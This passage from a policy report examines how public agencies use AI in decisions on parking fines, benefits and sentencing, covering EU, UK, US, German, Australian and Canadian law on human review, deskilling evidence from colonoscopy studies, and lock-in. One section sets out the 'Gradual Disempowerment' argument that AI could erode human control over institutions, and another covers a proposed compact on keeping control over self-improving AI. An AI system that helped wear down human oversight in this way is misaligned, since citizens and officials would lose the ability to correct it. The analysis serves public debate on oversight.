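Officials' attitudes matter too, because they may hand over to AI the human contact that Coglianese wants to preserve. In *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, König and Weissmueller (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which 300 German civil servants chose whether to delegate conversations that normally call for empathy, producing 3,000 observations. Saving work and following the organisation's norms had some influence, but whether the AI would serve clients well mattered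 most by a clear margin. This is encouraging about their motives, but the choices were hypothetical, and officials may misjudge how well a chatbot serves people, particularly if they no longer talk to those people.

### A parking fine, a disability benefit and a prison sentence

A council could let software issue parking fines because the rule takes no judgment to apply, a photograph provides evidence about the individual car, and the council can refund a mistake. The notice should show the photograph, the time and the rule, and the driver should be able to reach someone who can cancel the fine, whether because the plate was cloned or her passenger was ill. Having an official approve every fine in advance would add little. Councillors would still have to answer for the system as a whole. If the software allowed one hour where the street sign allowed two, they should refund every driver it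 had fined, not only those who appealed.

Disability benefits are a harder case, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food, and medical records may not show how much a person's pain varies from day to day. Yet a human judge may refuse nine claims in ten. If software were more accurate, requiring an official to make every decision would mean more wrong refusals. The arguments for human involvement don't require this, but they do support letting the claimant see the evidence and talk to someone before a refusal takes effect. She should also get reasons that connect the evidence to the legal test, and an appeal to a person who can change the result. The Nevada plan would fall short if its referees had only five minutes for each ruling, even though a person would sign each one.

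For a prison sentence, it is unclear what greater accuracy would mean. A court may need to predict whether the defendant will offend again, and a machine may do that better. But the court also has to decide how much punishment he deserves, and no later event will show whether four years was right. A program trained on past sentences can only predict what judges usually do, including their prejudices. Huq himself considers machines unsuitable for decisions with a moral component. Language models have since become fluent in moral argument, but if one chose the sentence, however well it argued, there would still be no person who had judged the defendant and could answer for imprisoning him.

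The case for forbidding machine decisions is therefore strongest in sentencing, though not conclusive. Human sentencing has serious faults, but a court could use software to reduce them while leaving the decision to the judge. The judge would record a provisional sentence before seeing the range of sentences in similar cases, then explain any large departure from that range. The defendant could challenge that explanation on appeal.

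## What does the law require when a machine takes part in a decision?

Few laws reserve public decisions for people outright. More often, legislators restrict decisions made without a person considering the case, or tell agencies how to organise human review, while courts ask whether the official who held a power actually used it. A single refusal of benefits can fall under several of these rules, and which ones apply may depend on what the official did before signing it.

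### Decisions that nobody has considered

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The article remains in force in the EU, according to Eduverse's annotated online copy of the law, *Automated individual decision-making*.

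In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, read this right as a ban, which an agency can break even if nobody complains. The ban has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. A benefits agency will usually need such a law, because it has no contract with claimants, and people who need the money for rent can hardly refuse consent. The law must at least let claimants give their side, challenge the decision and have a person intervene.

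She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, the court held that this information must make clear how the system used the person's data, and that a bare formula isn't enough. One way to explain this is to show how different data would have changed the result. For the warehouse claimant, the most useful explanation would be that the agency would have paid her if her employer's return had listed a dismissal.

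The ban covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency may try to escape it by adding a person to sign them. Yet many discrimination risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, as Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study for the Council of Europe.

### When a score settles the later decision

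*OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA judgment, narrowed that gap. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

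The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA then needs one of the three exceptions, even if a bank employee signed the refusal. The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

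The same reasoning could apply to a ministry that sends risk scores to local benefit offices. It is less clear how far the reasoning applies when one agency both produces and uses a score, because the court was worried that no one would be responsible when separate organisations did so.

It is also unclear how strong the influence has to be. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of lending practice, in which lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. Near-total agreement, like a low override rate, can mislead because it could mean either that the software is accurate or that the officer is inattentive.

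### Britain's change from a ban to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) after leaving the EU, but Parliament later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Similar provisions for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), came fully into force the same day, but they cover decisions with legal effects only if those effects are adverse.

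A British agency may now automate most significant decisions if it follows Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and allow them to respond, to have a person intervene, and to contest the result. Benefits law already allowed automated decisions, since the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for running it.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. An agency can use such data in a fully automated decision only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either required or authorised by law or necessary for a contract. This rule covers a disability claim based on medical records, but normally not an unemployment claim based on wage records.

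Article 22D lets ministers declare, by regulations that Parliament must approve, that a specified kind of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to stop departments from passing off a signature as a review, or to exempt a department's existing procedure from the safeguards.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", but doesn't define that phrase. It only requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal characteristics such as reliability or health.

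The fullest answer so far is in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. For human involvement to count, it has to come before the decision takes effect. The reviewer should assess the decision while their assessment can still change the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the authority to alter it. They should also understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. Designing the software, typing in the data or reviewing a later appeal doesn't count, although an appeal can be one of the safeguards.

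These criteria apply to each decision separately. If officials check a random 5% of claims, decisions on the other 95% are still solely automated. At level 3, where a refusal goes out unless an officer stops it, only the refusals the officer actually assessed have had meaningful human involvement.

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* resembles the warehouse claim. A recruitment tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and was trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated. Most employers it questioned thought their tools supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that many decisions had no meaningful human involvement.

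Two people whose cases go through the same office on the same day can therefore have different legal rights, and neither can tell from the letter which apply. The problem isn't new. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier advice from British and EU regulators that reviewers must not "routinely" apply a recommendation. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) still found evidence that organisations were applying the idea inconsistently.

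The draft guidance may also leave a loophole for simple software. Under the guidance, a system doesn't make a decision if it only applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A department with a fixed formula like Robodebt's might argue that its software made no decision. The guidance counts refusing a benefit as a legal effect, but the department would say that the effect matters only if there is a decision.

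None of this guidance is final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice is due to follow (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Meanwhile, officials have to apply the Act, and their best guide to its central phrase is a draft.

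### Duties to build and staff the review

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. These systems include software that public authorities use to assess whether someone is eligible for essential benefits.

Article 14 requires the companies that supply such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*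 notes that public authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

These duties would have covered many of the conditions the officer lacked in the warehouse claim. But the Act doesn't say how to measure whether oversight is effective, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since training about it prevented only some errors in the flight experiments. An agency could train its staff well and still give them only four minutes for a check that takes twelve, and it would then be hard to call the oversight effective.

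Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Partly because of this delay, EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. The rules for benefits software and similar systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. AI in the EU's large border and visa databases need not comply until the end of 2030 if it is in service before August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates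 and transitional provisions*.

A refused claimant therefore can't yet rely on Article 14 or 26. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 will let her ask the agency to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. She will have this right even if an official considered her claim carefully, so it goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR.

Some software that influences decisions may still fall outside the high-risk rules. Article 6 exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A supplier might claim this exemption for a program that summarises benefit files, although a summary that begins "resigned voluntarily" can strongly influence the decision on a claim.

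### Who may decide, and how much they must find out

Long before AI, administrative law dealt with officials who signed other people's work. The legal analysis starts with the power a statute gives an official and then turns to how the official used it.

Germany limits automation by the type of decision. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A fixed parking charge could qualify, but not a permit that an official may grant or withhold. The section doesn't cover software that recommends a result to an official, so an authority can also avoid this limit by having an official sign off on the recommendation.

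German law has a separate rule for social benefits, in section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. An office may automate a decision unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it. The office must also consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and that the automated procedure wouldn't find by itself. The warehouse claimant reported such a fact when she wrote that her employer had dismissed her. If the software compared only official records and ignored her statement, the office would have broken this rule, even if the software was usually accurate.

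English law has no general ban of this kind, but officials must inform themselves properly. The duty takes its name from Tameside, a council near Manchester that wanted to keep its selective schools. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with a plan to abolish them, and in 1976 the House of Lords ruled that he had no adequate basis for finding the council unreasonable. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

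An officer who receives an AI recommendation has the same duty. In the warehouse claim, the officer has to decide whether the employer dismissed the claimant, not whether the software recommends refusal. If the officer can see that the claimant's account contradicts the return, refusing her claim without looking for any further evidence would be hard to defend.

The case is harder when the summary leaves out the claimant's account, because the officer sees no conflict and has no particular reason to ask. English courts usually let officials decide how far to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable official would have stopped inquiring at that point, as the High Court confirmed in 2014 in a dispute over the reburial of Richard III. The claimant would have to argue that relying on the summary was unreasonable. She would have a much better chance if the agency's audits had shown that the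 software often missed letters.

The remedy is limited as well. A court that finds a breach normally cancels the decision and sends it back to the agency, which may lawfully refuse her again after a proper inquiry. For a single claim, an appeal to a benefits tribunal is usually more useful, because the tribunal can decide for itself whether the employer dismissed her. The Tameside duty is more useful for challenging a method that affects thousands of people.

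Australian courts have had to consider whether a computer's output counts as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to accept a lump sum in full settlement of his debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. The court held, by two to one, that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A rule that seems to protect human judgement therefore let the government go back on a letter that a citizen had trusted.

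Australian social security law avoids this result by treating a computer's decision as the decision of the department's head. That makes someone legally responsible for the decision, but it doesn't require anyone to read the file. Since the Robodebt inquiry, the government has consulted on a general framework for automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will also require federal agencies and larger companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make. The duty covers recommendations as well as automated decisions, but a claimant can't learn from a general policy whether software affected the refusal of her claim.

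### Instructions to government departments

Governments can also bind their own departments without passing a law. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal systems that make or support an administrative decision, so a system is still covered when an official takes part. Before using a system, a department must fill in a questionnaire that rates the system's likely impact from level I to level IV, and publish the result. The visa assessment that Das and colleagues compared with applicants' discussions was produced this way. The department must also give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

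A person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, but the system may decide alone at the lower levels. Level II covers moderate effects that are probably short-lived and reversible, so a department might place a twelve-week refusal there and automate it completely, even though a claimant could lose her home in that time. Departments fill in the questionnaire about their own systems, and the Treasury Board is responsible for enforcing the directive it issued. A claimant has no simple way to sue a department for choosing the wrong level.

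In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal agencies similar instructions. Its 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required public consultation, notice, monitoring, and human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions, according to Abiri. In April 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, whose strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, including decisions on access to government services.

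Agencies have to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, so the duties have applied since April 2026. An agency is supposed to stop using a system that doesn't meet them, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The new list omits M-24-10's separate duties to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to offer an opt-out where practicable. Without notice, a claimant may not know to ask a reviewer about the AI's output.

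### One refusal under three systems

Suppose the software recommends refusing the warehouse claim, and its summary lists the claimant as having resigned. The officer has full power to disagree. He reads the summary, spends two minutes on the claim and signs without opening her statement. The table compares this with a case in which he reads all the evidence and reaches his own view. The American column is for a federal benefit.

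| | EU | UK | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| He only signs | Banned, unless a law authorises automated refusals and protects her rights | Allowed, with the Article 22C safeguards | High-impact rules apply if the AI was a principal basis for the refusal |
| He really decides | Article 22 probably doesn't apply, unless the recommendation itself counts as the decision | Article 22C doesn't apply | High-impact rules may still apply |
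| Duties about the quality of review | AI Act, from December 2027 | Draft guidance and the Tameside duty | M-25-21, since April 2026 |

His two-minute check would probably fail the British regulator's draft test, because he had the authority to change the result but didn't consider the relevant data. An EU court might well agree. In the EU, though, the refusal may be unlawful from the start, while in Britain the agency can lawfully automate it and would be at fault for not giving her the safeguards. If he had read everything, she would have had a real review but no right to those safeguards.

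The American rules depend on how much the AI contributed, so a human signature matters less. But they probably wouldn't cover this claim, because the states run unemployment insurance and M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. Older law would protect the claimant instead. The federal government pays states to administer the scheme only if people who are refused benefits can have a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. She could produce the dismissal letter at that hearing, and it wouldn't matter whether a person or a program had first overlooked it. Claimants in the EU and Britain can appeal too, and for many of them that will be a quicker way to get paid than arguing about automation.

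A claimant who wants to argue about automation has to find out what happened during those two minutes. The agency holds nearly all the evidence, although the GDPR requires it to be able to show that it complied. The ICO wants agencies to record how a person took part in each decision, and a log showing that the officer never opened her statement would be strong evidence for her case. An agency could avoid most of these disputes by giving the Article 22C safeguards to everyone it refuses with the help of software, however carefully an official read the file.

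## Do people lose skill and control as reliance on AI grows?

A law can give officials the power to take over from software, but they also need to know how to do the work. If software has handled most claims for five years, some officials may have forgotten how to process them, and newer staff may never have learned.

Bainbridge (1983) made the standard argument about this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about industrial plant operators. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Operators then need more skill than usual because the plant is behaving strangely, but they have had hardly any practice while the automatic system was doing the work.

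Physical skill fades first in the timing and size of adjustments. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects, and can't tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged it. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had gained as manual operators, which their successors would not have.

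A benefits officer hired after the agency automated its ordinary claims might never learn to spot a false return from an employer. This problem is harder to fix than complacency, because paying attention again doesn't restore a lost skill.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using an image-recognition system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. They used the system only on some days.

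The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

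But the study wasn't randomized, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, nearly doubled to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

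On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done without AI before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. But a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection, both on days with AI and on days without it.

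A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
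|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. A moderate loss of skill is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors also had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss.

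Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The fall in the Polish study may therefore disappear once people stop using AI, which would fit both studies. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. The claim that AI makes doctors less skilled is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from one study with serious confounders.

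### From hospitals to benefit offices

No one seems to have made comparable measurements of public officials, so applying these results to government is extrapolation. The Behavioural Insights Team found no lasting effect on people who lost access to their chatbot, but those people were members of the public who had used it only briefly.

An officer might recover lost skills faster than an endoscopist, because he can look up a forgotten rule and rarely has to act within seconds. But the Polish doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI and handled the instrument themselves in all of them, while an officer whose agency has automated its ordinary claims may not decide one for months. He also gets less feedback than a doctor who sends a growth to a laboratory.

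New staff may be at greater risk than experienced staff. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on medicine, describes earlier accounts in which trainees lose the chance to repeat a task and have someone correct them. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls it "never-skilling" when people rely on AI before they have learned the job. An agency can detect a fading skill by comparing officers with their own past results. Recent recruits have no past results, so the agency would have to compare them with recruits who trained before it introduced the software.

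### What an agency or a parliament can lose

Even if its officers keep their skills, an agency can lose its institutional knowledge, its freedom to change suppliers, or its ability to carry out what elected politicians decide.

| Loss | Example in an unemployment office | What would help to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | An officer no longer recognises a doubtful employer's return | Practice with feedback |
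| Institutional knowledge | Nobody remembers which employers often filed false returns, or how staff found out | Written reasons, and experienced staff who train others |
| Independence from a vendor | Only the supplier can change how the software applies the twelve-week rule | Data and rules that another supplier can use |
| Political control | Parliament shortens the twelve weeks, but nobody in government can confirm that the software has changed | Officials who can test the system, and a real power to replace it |

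An agency can lose institutional knowledge when experienced staff are replaced or leave, even if no individual's skills decline. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, cites an example from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Indiana introduced online forms and a call centre with newly hired staff in place of interviews with career caseworkers. The new staff lacked the experience to handle complex cases, and refusals rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. The case involved outsourcing and ordinary automation, not modern AI, and the call centre was also overwhelmed with paperwork, so lost knowledge wasn't the only cause of the problems.

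An agency can become more dependent on a supplier even if its product isn't the best. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises research on lock-in, which often comes from sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others. Once an agency's forms, staff manuals and appeal procedures all fit one supplier's software, switching to a better product may not be worth the disruption. The supplier can then raise its price or change the underlying model, and the agency has little choice but to accept.

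### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies could lose control in a similar way, without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, economies and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting. They also influence them indirectly, because institutions can't run without people's work, taxes and cooperation.
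3. If AI does more of that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those things more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, can spend the money on lobbying for weaker rules.
6. People could end up unable to steer their institutions or even to secure what they need to live, perhaps permanently.

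The third step is the least obvious, because Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue. They expect elections to matter less, though, as politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and tell them what the law is. They also compare a future state that taxes AI companies with today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, need less from their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Governments also depend on officials, police and soldiers who may refuse an order, and replacing them with software could remove that check.

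People can lose skill and control even when each decision to delegate is sensible. Suppose a benefits agency automates clear claims because the software makes fewer mistakes on them. Three years later it automates unclear claims for the same reason, and then it lets the software draft changes to the rules because it has processed more cases than any official. Each step might reduce errors, but by the end ministers no longer need thousands of officials to carry out a policy, and few officials meet enough claimants to warn that it is going wrong. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026), a conceptual essay, similarly argues that thousands of AI decisions can each be defensible but add up to something nobody intended.

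Trying to solve one part of the problem can make another worse. A government might tax AI companies and pay an income to people who have lost their jobs. This would protect them from poverty, but they would depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

The argument rests on a mechanism and historical comparisons, so it gives little idea of how likely the outcome is. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong. Existing democracies might resist the pressure in the same way, though they have never had to do so while needing fewer officials and soldiers.

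### Could people take control back?

Jedlička objects that this account treats people as onlookers. It includes feedback that speeds up the decline but not feedback that would slow it, such as political conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters used a 2023 strike to demand rules on AI. Countries also differ in how they regulate technology and protect workers, so a loss of control in one need not become global.

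These examples suggest that people would probably resist, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the early revolts often didn't last. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need. They also think AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow. Resistance may therefore be more likely to succeed if people organise while institutions still need them.

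Courts and elected politicians have regained control of automated systems before, ending income averaging in Australia and the profiling of unemployed people in Poland. But it took years, even though lawyers could explain what was wrong with these fixed formulas and Polish job centres still had counsellors who could work without the profiles. If a court cancels a more complex system, there might be nobody left to do the work.

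Competition between suppliers could help an agency keep control, because an agency that can choose between them doesn't have to accept bad terms from one. However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between countries and between companies is one of the main pressures to delegate to AI, because those that keep people in charge may fall behind.

Reliance on a tool doesn't always grow. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's sentencing score influenced judges less over time. Those judges still did the whole job themselves, so they could ignore the score without taking on extra work. An office can't as easily ignore an AI agent that does the work its staff used to do.

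### Keeping a delegation reversible

An agency can reduce its dependence in several ways, though all of them cost money in years when nothing goes wrong.

The simplest remedy is regular practice without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, and the transplant society's paper recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. The Polish study suggests that practice alone may not be enough. If AI did cause the fall in detection, it did so even though the doctors worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after its introduction. Benefits officers should therefore also get feedback on the decisions they make without AI. They could decide a few claims a day without the software, and a colleague could later check those decisions against the full evidence.

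An agency also needs enough people to run the service if the software fails. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a month and an officer needs 40 minutes to decide one by hand. Working seven hours a day for 20 days, each officer can decide 210 claims, so the agency would need 48 officers. If it has kept only 14 for difficult cases, they can decide 2,940 claims, and the backlog will grow by about 7,000 a month.

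Few agencies would pay 34 extra officers to wait for a failure. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants that can stop simply and cheaply, but noted that an aircraft has to keep flying. A benefits service is more like the aircraft, because claimants still have rent to pay. The agency could plan a reduced service in which officers decide the most urgent claims and everyone else receives a provisional payment. Some of these payments would be wrong, so the agency should decide in advance whether to ask for the money back.

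Exit terms in a contract can limit an agency's dependence on a supplier. They should give the agency its records, decision rules and logs in a form that others can use, and require the supplier to keep the service running while the agency switches to another. But the agency still needs staff who understand what it receives. And if the new supplier uses the same underlying AI model, switching won't remove a fault in that model.

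Legislators can set a date on which a delegation to AI ends unless they renew it, so that the agency has to justify continuing it. Over time, though, renewal could become a formality, and legislators can't realistically refuse it if no one can do the work without the software. They could make renewal depend on recent evidence of how well staff perform without the software.

A planned shutdown would provide some of that evidence. The agency would turn the software off in one office for a day and see whether staff could find the files, apply the current rules and pay people. This would test the manual plan, and moving a sample of cases to another system would test the exit terms. One day with advance warning would be easier to handle than a month-long failure, so the agency should treat a good result with caution.

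Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. A finance ministry is likely to be least willing to pay for training in those cases. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the more a limit on AI costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the wider loss of human control.

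### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control over AI systems. He was mainly concerned about AI that improves itself without human direction, which he said "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

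- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn about them.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

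The second and third guardrails would require companies that build AI to disclose information and let outsiders examine their work. The first could also demand a lot of a benefits agency, which to step in would need staff who can recognise a failure, a way to stop the software and a way to keep paying claimants. The proposal doesn't discuss these requirements. It also doesn't address the slower process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because ministers could come to need fewer people to govern even if every system did exactly what ministers wanted.

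The compact is still a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute has not yet published the standards it wants other countries to discuss. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home.

Burnham also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work. A bill before Parliament would make essential services such as health and energy report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office has so far promised only to review whether the new rules should apply to government services.
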